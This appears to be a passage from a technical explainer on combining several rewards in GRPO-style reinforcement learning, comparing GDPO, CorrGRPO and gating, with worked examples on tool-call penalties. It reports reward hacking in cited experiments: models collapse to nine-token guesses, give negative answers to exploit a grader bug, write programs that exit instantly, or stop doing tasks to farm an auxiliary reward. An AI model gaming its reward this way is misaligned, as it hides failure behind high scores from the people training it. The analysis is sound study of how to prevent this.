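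This can reverse the designer's preference. Suppose the model never answers a question correctly from memory but succeeds 20% of the time after three searches. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, searching earns 0.17 on average and guessing earns 0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If one rollout searches and the other guesses, the searching rollout gets an advantage of +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, for an average of −0.6. Training then discourages searching even though it earns more. If half the rollouts search, the average is still −0.42 in groups of four and −0.16 in groups of eight. It turns positive by groups of sixteen, where it is rare for every search rollout to fail.

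Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by its correlation with the advantage. With weights already included in the components, they show that for large groups this correlation is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_k}$$

If the components are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_k / \sigma_R$, so the component with the largest spread has the most influence. The penalty's correlation with the advantage is 0.03 in the first group above and 1 in the second. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into Japanese with two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more, and in a Llama model trained with GRPO, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model produced a simple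 English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and the sentence received a readability score of 0.99.

### When a small bonus takes over

The amplification in failed groups has ruined real training runs. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also earned a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. This extra reward could add at most 0.1 over a whole rollout, but every run that kept it under ordinary group normalisation collapsed. The agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly and completing almost no tasks.

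Cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not shrink the largest advantages in failed groups, which stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend. These advantages can exceed the values in the table because Wang's software normalises over every step in a group, up to 200 at a time. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the final success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 1.0% to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for a baseline without the prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every rollout failed gave 39.6%. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, but a gap of 50 points is far larger than the noise Wang measured.

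Amplification alone does not explain the collapse. The healthy baselines had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions that went through the same division. When Wang tried a random reward with the same spread, which the agent could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but the agent did not collapse. The prediction reward was worse because the agent could raise it without doing the task, by staying where little changed. A tool-call penalty has the same weakness, since an agent can always avoid it by making no calls.

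Amplification may be useful in other settings. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model on mathematics problems without reference answers, rewarding responses that agreed with the majority. They added an auxiliary reward that favoured some of those responses over others. It could change the reward by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it could never lift a minority answer above a majority one. But when all the responses agreed, normalisation cancelled its weight, and it alone determined the advantages. The better of their two auxiliary signals improved average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points over training without an auxiliary reward. Their derivation shows that capping an auxiliary reward protects the ranking of the responses but does not limit its effect on the update.

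### Normalising each component separately

Group normalisation also erases differences between groups that a designer might want to keep. The Nvidia paper *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. These seem to deserve a stronger update than totals of 0 and 1, but GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages. Like the paper, the table divides by $G-1$ when calculating the standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 where the tables above would have ±1.

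| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It normalises the components before adding them, in three steps:

1. Within each group, normalise every component separately: $A_{k,i} = (r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k) / \sigma_k$.
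2. Multiply the results by their weights and add them: $S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$.
3. Subtract the mean of $S$ over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

When the totals are 0 and 2, the rollouts differ on both rewards. Each reward contributes ±0.71 in the first step, and the second step adds these to get ±1.41. When the totals are 1 and 2, the rollouts differ on only one reward, so the result is ±0.71. The third step, which the table leaves out, rescales all groups equally to stop the advantages growing as designers add components. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the first two steps, without weights, four months earlier.

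Decoupled normalisation can also give different advantages to rollouts in a group that have the same total reward. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that under GRPO a rollout's advantage depends only on its total, however finely graded the components are. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. The first three all have a total of 1, and GRPO gives each +0.58. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the correct rollout +0.73 and the two well-formatted ones +0.42, because success on a component counts for more when fewer rollouts in the group achieve it.

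This does not work for every tie. Liu, Dong and colleagues mention three rollouts that each total 1, scoring 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero, as under GRPO.

### What a weight means in GDPO

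GDPO applies the weight after normalisation, as the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also shows. This prevents the amplification in failed groups, provided that the designer puts the 0.01 in the weight rather than in the component. If the component is the number of calls and its weight is −0.01, the advantages for the harder question range only from +0.013 to −0.013 before the batch step.

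But if the component is already "minus 0.01 per call" and has a weight of 1, the first step divides out the 0.01. Rollouts A to D then get advantages of +0.37, +1.63, +0.26 and −2.26. C, which guessed wrongly, gets nearly the same advantage as A, which was correct. Ichihara and colleagues present this insensitivity to a component's scale as a benefit because designers no longer have to tune the scales by hand, but it is a problem for a penalty whose scale is meant to set its strength.

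Even in the right place, the weight sets the penalty per standard deviation of calls, which varies between groups, rather than per call. If four rollouts make 1, 1, 1 and 2 calls, the normalised scores are the same as for 1, 1, 1 and 40 calls, so the agent gets the same penalty for one extra call as for 39. A designer who pays a fixed amount for each search cannot express that cost with a fixed GDPO weight.

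### The tool-calling experiment

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on the ToolRL task described earlier. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, and repeated each run five times. The table gives results on version 3 of BFCL, averaged over the five runs.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
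| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Average accuracy here is the unweighted mean of three sections of the benchmark, so it is not comparable with the overall accuracy in the ToolRL ablations. No model reached 5% on one of the three, which consists of multi-turn tasks. GDPO improved on GRPO in all three sections for both models. The average gains are modest (2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger), and the paper gives no spread for the benchmark scores. The next section covers its experiments with different weights and with gating on mathematics problems.

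Leaving out the standard deviation is the simplest way to keep a weight fixed, but in this experiment the model never learned the required format, although its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes this to instability. The variance formula suggests a more specific explanation. Correctness has a range six times as wide as format, so format differences are small within most groups. When all four rollouts have the same correctness score, ordinary GRPO amplifies their format differences to full strength, and the model learns the format from those groups. Without the division, those differences contribute little. This amplification makes a tiny call penalty dangerous, but it may also be why a small format reward works.

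With a single reward, the evidence on whether to divide is mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which uses the number puzzle Countdown, dividing lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 85% to 60% but left a 3-billion-parameter model's almost unchanged. *Learning to Correct* (2026) reports faster learning on a maze task when dividing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) finds no clear difference in question-answering ability.

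GDPO has also done less well elsewhere. In Wang's experiments, a similar method prevented the collapse, but the agents completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of the tasks in the final evaluation, below their matched baselines. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's record of training runs, lists four attempts at normalising components separately, none of which beat a single summed reward with gated auxiliary rewards. It attributes this to dilution, since correctness counts for no more than any of the other four components. The evidence is thin, because one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, but the diagnosis follows from the formula. Ichihara and colleagues show that with $K$ uncorrelated components of equal weight, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. With five components, that is 0.45 for each, including correctness.

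### Dividing by correlations instead

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only the divisor, which in GRPO is the standard deviation. They regard part of the standard deviation's effect as useful. When two components rise and fall together, they carry overlapping information, and their positive covariance enlarges the divisor so that the overlap does not count twice. But a component with a large scale can dominate the divisor even if it does not overlap with the others. In one of their examples, one component accounts for 91% of the variance although it is almost unrelated to the other two.

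CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the correlation coefficient $\rho_{jk}$, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the scales:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k \rho_{jk}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Each component that varies within the group adds 1 to the sum, because its correlation with itself is 1, and components that don't vary add nothing. On the harder question only the penalty varies, so the divisor is 1 and the advantages run from +0.015 to −0.015. For rollouts A to D, correctness and the penalty both vary and are uncorrelated, so the divisor is $\sqrt{2}$.

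CorrGRPO has the same numerator as GRPO, so it multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number. This changes how much each group counts in the batch but not the direction of its update, and rollouts with equal totals remain tied. It also does not recover the distinction that motivated GDPO. With totals of 0 and 2, the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so the divisor is 2 and the advantages are ±0.5, the same as for totals of 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues would consider this correct, since they do not want a duplicated reward to double the update.

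They compared CorrGRPO with GRPO on three kinds of task:

- **Tool calling:** Average accuracy on API-Bank rose by 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The share of entirely correct calls on held-out ToolRL examples also rose for all three. The percentages fit a test of only 71 scored examples, though, so those gains amount to three, one and one additional correct answers.
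- **Programming:** Average accuracy on four benchmarks improved at all four model sizes. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, it was 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO.
- **Security:** The agents had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool results. On Agent Security Bench, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and by 3.3 and 1.3 points for the other two models.

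Only the programming experiments include GDPO, and no experiment includes GRPO without the standard deviation. CorrGRPO is identical to that variant whenever just one component varies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the correlations and how much from no longer dividing by a very small standard deviation. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO gave 48.2% on the programming benchmarks, slightly less than GDPO alone.

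The formula can also produce very large advantages when one component is a tool-call penalty. Suppose both correct rollouts in a group made three calls and both wrong ones made none. Correctness and the penalty then have a correlation of −1, so the correlations sum to zero and only the small constant is left in the divisor. With a penalty of 0.01 per call and the constant in the published code, the advantages are about ±485, where GRPO would give ±1. The two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards in the security experiments cannot cause this, because every rollout has the same total when the two rewards are perfectly opposed. A designer who adds a call penalty would need to cap the advantages.

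### What each method gives up

The table compares the methods at a penalty of 0.01 per call. The last two columns cover the harder question, on which every answer was wrong. The GDPO rows omit the batch step.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Wrong, 0 calls | Wrong, 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.98 | 1.02 | −0.96 | −1.04 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| GRPO without standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.48 | −0.52 | 0.015 | −0.015 |
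| GDPO, 0.01 as the weight | 0.99 | 1.01 | −0.99 | −1.01 | 0.013 | −0.013 |
| GDPO, 0.01 inside the component | 0.37 | 1.63 | 0.26 | −2.26 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.34 | −0.37 | 0.015 | −0.015 |

GRPO gets a strong signal from every group whose rewards differ at all, but the effective penalty per tool call varies between questions. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps that penalty the same on every question, but the model may never learn a component with a small range. GDPO lets the designer set the influence of each component directly, but not a fixed penalty per call. CorrGRPO keeps the designer's ratios within each group, but its advantages grow with the scale of the reward, so doubling every component doubles them, while GRPO's stay the same.

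For a tool-call penalty, the choice matters most early in training, when a weak model often fails every attempt in a group. Most groups of four from the untrained web agent described earlier would contain no success. Under GRPO, a penalty of any size would determine the update in each of those groups where the number of calls differed between attempts.

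## Why the easiest reward wins, and how gating prevents it

Lowering the weight of an auxiliary reward is the obvious way to stop a model from pursuing it at the expense of correct answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model. They gave one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, right or wrong. They trained with four weights on the length reward, then repeated the runs with gating, so that only correct answers could earn it. The table gives GDPO's results on AIME, a competition exam.

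| Weight on length | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens | Accuracy, gated | Over 4,000 tokens, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight barely changed the model's behaviour. Reducing it to 0.25 had a visible but small effect, given that the untrained model exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers. The pattern was the same under GRPO, where 2.1% of answers exceeded the limit at full weight, 2.3% at 0.5 and 4.9% at 0.25. Under GDPO, accuracy stayed below the untrained model's 55.4% at every weight.

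An example shows why the weight on the length reward has to fall so far. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers to a question are correct, and that one of the correct answers is too long. GDPO normalises the two rewards separately, so this answer gets +1 for correctness and, because it is the only one of the 16 that is too long, −3.87 for length. Its total is −2.87 when the length weight is 1, −0.94 at 0.5 and +0.03 at 0.25. Training therefore discourages this correct answer until the weight drops to about a quarter. The exact threshold depends on how many of the answers are correct.

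With the gate, seven answers earn the length reward and nine do not. The long correct answer now gets −0.88 for length, so its total is +0.12 even with the length reward at full weight, while the wrong answers each total −1.88.

AIME has only 30 questions, so the rise from 53.1% to 57.7% amounts to fewer than two questions. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose by less, from 68.8% to 70.4%. Under GRPO at full weight, the gate left average accuracy at 68.3% while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. Liu and colleagues report that changing the weight has more predictable effects once the length reward is gated. This is clear for GRPO, where the over-long share on AIME climbs steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight falls. Under GDPO, almost all of the change comes as the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.75.

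### A wrong weight or an easier reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a reward misweighted if it covers everything the designer cares about but in the wrong proportions. In their example, a traffic controller should keep both commuting times and acceleration low, but its reward gives acceleration too little weight. They trained agents other than language models on nine flawed rewards for tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing. Four of the rewards were misweighted, and only one of those, which penalised lane changes too little, led to a drop in the true reward. The other five measured the wrong quantity, or the right one in too few places, and four of them led to a drop.

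A wrong weight can do more harm than those results suggest. One of the three harmless cases, an Atari game in which the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, became harmful with longer training, as the true reward rose at first and then fell.

For language models, the weights matter less than how easily each reward can be earned. A model can always write a shorter answer or make fewer tool calls, but it cannot always find the right answer. Li and colleagues analyse this difference in a simple mathematical model with one prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, one primary and one auxiliary. The policy chooses among three actions, two of which can earn a reward. The table gives the probability of each outcome for those two.

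| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary action | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Primary action | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

The number $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt at the primary reward succeeds when the two rewards do not occur together. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, but the primary action can fail and earn nothing.

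A rule $f$ for combining the rewards is symmetric if it pays the same for the primary reward alone as for the auxiliary reward alone. A plain sum does this. Under any symmetric rule, the auxiliary action has the higher expected reward, by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr]$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the payment for one success and $f(0,0)$ the payment for none. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for making at most one tool call, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Answering from memory is the auxiliary action, and it is right 10% of the time. Searching is right 91% of the time but usually takes several calls. The plain sum gives 1.10 on average for answering from memory and 1.01 for searching.

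Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1, whatever the starting policy, as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1 and one success earns a higher reward than none. In one calculation with the same $\eta$ and $\rho$, the policy starts nine times as likely to choose the primary action as the auxiliary one. The primary action becomes more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates the auxiliary action has a probability of 99%.

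The drift occurs because the plain sum of the rewards ranks the auxiliary action higher. Group normalisation is not the cause, since the result also holds without dividing by the standard deviation. If the designer's true goal gives the primary reward a weight of $w_P$ and the auxiliary reward a smaller weight of $w_A$, the drift is reward hacking exactly when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. For a designer who cares only about correctness, the drift is harmful unless $\rho$ is zero.

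If training followed the expected reward exactly, the designer could repair the reward in this model by setting the auxiliary weight below $\rho$ times the primary weight, and the primary action would win. This rule fails under GRPO on hard prompts because normalisation cancels the auxiliary weight in groups where every answer fails, as the previous section showed. For incompatible rewards and $\rho = 0.3$, Li and colleagues found that a policy that initially favoured the auxiliary action kept favouring it even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary one. With $\rho$ at 0.75 or above, the primary action won with any auxiliary weight smaller than the primary one. A training set contains both hard and easy prompts, so a weight that is safe on one prompt can fail on another.

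The model simplifies training considerably by using a single prompt, so nothing learned on one question carries over to the next, and by following the average update instead of sampled ones. The theorem establishes where training ends up but not how long it takes, and in one of the paper's calculations the takeover needs a million updates. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the auxiliary reward is certain and the primary one is not. If $\rho$ were 1, the action that was more probable at the start would win. The proof does not cover unequal weights, separately normalised rewards or rules that give no credit for earning the auxiliary reward alone, so the case against those rests on experiments.

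### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with correctness as the primary reward. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to any answer shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it went to any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so this reward imitates a bug in a grader. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems a model solves at least once in four attempts.

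| Rule | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
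| Gated | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward and a plain sum, both models stopped solving problems and wrote only an answer, about nine tokens long. The 4B model still scored higher (0.220) than before training, but the starting scores are artificially low. The untrained models averaged 479 and 497 tokens under a cap of 512, so many of their solutions must have been cut off before the answer. With the other auxiliary reward, nearly every final answer became negative.

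The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed on both models under the brevity reward. Under the negative-answer reward, they failed on the 1.7B model, which scored 0.040, but not on the 4B model, which scored 0.616 and gave negative answers only 4.1% of the time. On the 1.7B model, auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all led to the same collapse under this reward, though at different times. The 4B model may have avoided it because, according to the theory, a stronger model has fewer groups in which every answer fails. But the 4B model was not stronger at the start under this token cap, so this explanation is uncertain.

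Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives credit only to answers that satisfy both, so a wrong short answer earns nothing. Training still collapsed with the brevity reward, probably because a correct 300-token solution also earned nothing. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers were both correct and short. A guess without reasoning was right 12% to 21% of the time, so guessing was the quickest way to raise the reward.

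The Lagrangian method adjusts the auxiliary weight automatically, here to keep half of the answers short or negative. Once the models passed that target, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training continued on correctness alone, but the models did not recover. A model that writes only guesses no longer produces full solutions for training to reinforce, so removing a harmful reward may not undo its effects.

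Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not help either. The models collapsed when the penalty's coefficient was small and hardly learned anything when it was large.

In a programming task, programs earned the auxiliary reward by finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed. Under the plain sum of this reward and the correctness reward, 98% of the 1.7B model's programs and 91% of the 4B model's exited immediately. The models' pass@4 scores were 0.000 and 0.108, compared with 0.325 and 0.593 when only correctness was rewarded. With the gated rule, the scores were 0.335 and 0.585. With a 60-millisecond limit, which some correct programs could meet, the plain sum still reduced pass@4 to 0.096 and 0.350. The gated rule kept pass@4 at the correctness-only level and made the programs 11% to 14% faster.

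The damage varied more in other models, and the gated rule did not always have a large lead over the alternatives. Two Llama models with a 128-token target lost accuracy under every rule that shortened their answers. For the 8B model, accuracy was 0.766 when only correctness was rewarded, 0.627 with the gated rule, and above 0.6 with the Lagrangian method.

### How the gate works

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating. It multiplies everything by the reward that the designer trusts most, the anchor $R_{\text{anchor}}$:

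$$R = R_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The $R_k$ are the other rewards, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much each one counts. With one auxiliary reward and $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that fails the auxiliary reward earns 0.5, a correct answer that satisfies it earns 1, and every wrong answer earns 0. In the two-action model, this rule makes GRPO converge to the primary action from any starting policy, for any positive $\lambda$, as long as the primary action sometimes succeeds. Accuracy in training also varied little with $\lambda$. On the 1.7B model with the brevity reward, it stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as $\lambda$ went from 0.25 to 4.

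The next table shows the GRPO advantages of rollouts A to D under four of the rules, with an auxiliary reward of 1 for making at most one tool call. The last two columns show advantages for the harder question, where four wrong answers used 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls.

| Rule | A (correct, 3 calls) | B (correct, 1 call) | C (wrong, 0 calls) | D (wrong, 4 calls) | Harder question, 0 calls | Harder question, 3 calls |
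|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | +1 | −1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.88 | +1.10 | −0.88 | −1.10 | +1 | −1 |
| Minimum | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum gives C's wrong guess and A's correct answer the same reward. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 separate them but still train the agent to stop searching on the harder question. The minimum rule discourages A as strongly as the wrong answers. Only the gate ranks B above A and A above both wrong answers without training the agent to stop searching on the harder question. Its drawback is that it doesn't penalize D's four calls, so nothing stops an agent from searching at length on questions it will get wrong anyway.

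Even with a gate, the auxiliary habit can spread to wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on correctness alone, about 7% of its answers were short and wrong. With the gated brevity reward, 39% were, although such answers earned nothing, and the share of correct answers fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. The model apparently learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on the others. Similarly, an agent that learns to search less on easy questions could also search less on hard ones.

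To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how improbable each copy's outputs are under the original model, as an average per token (the reverse KL divergence). The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. The idea is that shortcuts such as a nine-token guess are very rare in the original model, so a reward that leads to one causes a large shift. Correctness became the anchor in every setting. For the 1.7B model, the brevity reward caused 12 times as much drift as correctness, and the negative-answer reward 23 times as much, though for the 4B model the smallest ratio was 2.8. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, by averaging over the original model's outputs, would have made brevity the anchor for the 4B model.

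This procedure could work badly with a tool-call reward. A model that already calls tools rarely can satisfy a reward for few calls while hardly changing, so the procedure would favor that reward over correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that little drift does not guarantee that a reward agrees with the true goal. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip this step and use the gate directly.

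Gates for agents take several forms. The one that *What Broke & Why* recommends for a search agent uses the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far the answer overlaps with the reference:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot (\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

The reward includes 73% of the auxiliary total for a perfect answer, 31% for an answer with an F1 of 0.5, and none for a worthless answer. The designer still has to limit the penalties, because a perfect answer scores less than a worthless one if the auxiliary total falls below about −1.37.

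In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) train software-engineering agents and count step rewards only if the high-level reward reaches a threshold. With a strict threshold, a weak agent again learns nothing from its good steps. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their programming experiments by giving partial credit for passed tests without a gate. Only the length reward requires a program to pass every test.

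### Two hundred tokens or four thousand

The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results on normalising each reward separately. Ichihara and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues found that it outperformed GRPO on most of their mathematics benchmarks. When Li and colleagues tested it, however, it collapsed as badly as the plain sum. They used Ichihara and colleagues' version, which lacks GDPO's batch step, but that step seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

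The length targets differ much more. Liu and colleagues set a target of 4,000 tokens and allowed up to 8,000 during training. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 93.6% of the questions in MATH, an easier benchmark than AIME, and exceeded the target on only 26.0%, so at least two thirds of its answers there were already correct and short enough. Li and colleagues set a target of 200 tokens. Their models averaged 310 to 328 tokens when trained on correctness alone, so a typical solution was longer than the target.

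Early training looked similar, however. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a gate, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO. A model that has to stay under 4,000 tokens can still rediscover correct solutions because it has room to reason, which a model that has settled on nine tokens lacks.

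The two-action model also suggests that compatibility matters. With $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, Li and colleagues calculate that training with separate normalisation ends at the auxiliary action when $\eta$ is 0.1. When $\eta$ is 0.2, it stays with the primary action from the same starting policy, though not from every other one. Separate normalisation corrects for one reward varying more than another, which was the problem in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, but not for one reward being easier to earn. For a tool-call penalty, the equivalent of a 200-token target is a limit below the number of calls most questions need.

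### When every answer is correct

A gate has no effect in a group where every answer is correct, because every answer then qualifies for the auxiliary reward. Differences in that reward determine the whole update. For example, under the gated rule in the table above, four correct answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GDPO this effect can be large enough to penalize a trivial difference in length more than a wrong answer. If eight answers are all correct and one has an auxiliary score just 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47. If four answers are correct with a full auxiliary score and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets only −1.87.

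Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, and gated a length reward on success in each task. Setting the gated rewards to zero raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. They did not report a run on correctness alone, so their results show that a gated length reward is better than an ungated one, but not that adding a length reward does not lower scores.

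Leng and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the auxiliary scores after normalisation, changing them only as much as needed to ensure that a response with a higher primary reward never gets a lower auxiliary score and that all responses with the maximum primary reward get the same auxiliary score. Average mathematics scores rose from 41.3 to 48.8 for Qwen3-4B and from 46.6 to 56.4 for Qwen3-8B.

The second condition removes too much for a designer who wants fewer tool calls. With a yes-or-no correctness reward, A and B would get the same auxiliary score, so the difference between one call and three would no longer affect training. In mathematics, the length reward for correct answers did fall during training. A second version drops the condition if the auxiliary reward tends to agree with the primary one among successful responses. But a yes-or-no reward gives all successful responses the same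 score, so it can never show that agreement. The method is better suited to auxiliary rewards that serve as hints towards the main goal than to those that represent real resource use.

### Changing the weights during training

The methods so far keep the weights fixed or give one reward priority. He and colleagues instead recalculate the weights at every step, on the grounds that models learn different rewards at different times. Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but GDPO normalises them to the same size as the differences in a reward that it is still learning. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), measures how spread out each reward is relative to its mean over the whole batch:

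$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

As a reward nears its maximum on almost every answer, its coefficient of variation $\mathrm{CV}_k$ shrinks and its weight shifts to the other rewards. In the ToolRL task, SAW shifted weight from correctness to format, and the format reward then plateaued earlier than under plain GRPO.

The effect on final performance was small. The table gives overall accuracy on version 4 of BFCL.

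| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

These figures average four evaluations of each model, which reduces the noise from testing but not from training. On a summarisation task scored out of 20, adding SAW raised GRPO's score by 0.60 points and GDPO's by 0.27. SAW increased training time by less than 3%, while a method that computes a separate gradient for each reward increased it by 159% to 189%. In Leng and colleagues' tests with gated rewards, SAW scored slightly below GDPO on two models and slightly above it on the third.

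SAW does not treat the primary reward differently from the others. It weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a yes-or-no reward that a share $p$ of answers earn, so the rarest reward gets the most weight. Before training, 2.4% of the answers from Li and colleagues' 1.7B model were short enough and 6.8% were correct, so SAW would have given brevity 63% of the weight. Once the model had learned to be brief, SAW would have shifted almost all of that weight to correctness. That might have been too late, because the Lagrangian runs also ended up rewarding only correctness, and by then the models had stopped solving problems.

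## Ways to charge for tool calls

Gating determines which rollouts a charge for tool calls can affect. The designer still has to choose how large the charge is and whether it should be the same for every call and question.

### Reasons for a charge

Tool calls take time and money, even after they return. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each result stays in the context, and the model processes it again on every later turn. If each result is 2,000 tokens long, an agent that makes ten calls processes 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens of results, while one that makes five calls processes 30,000. Halving the calls cuts this processing by 73%, although software that stores the processed context avoids much of the repetition.

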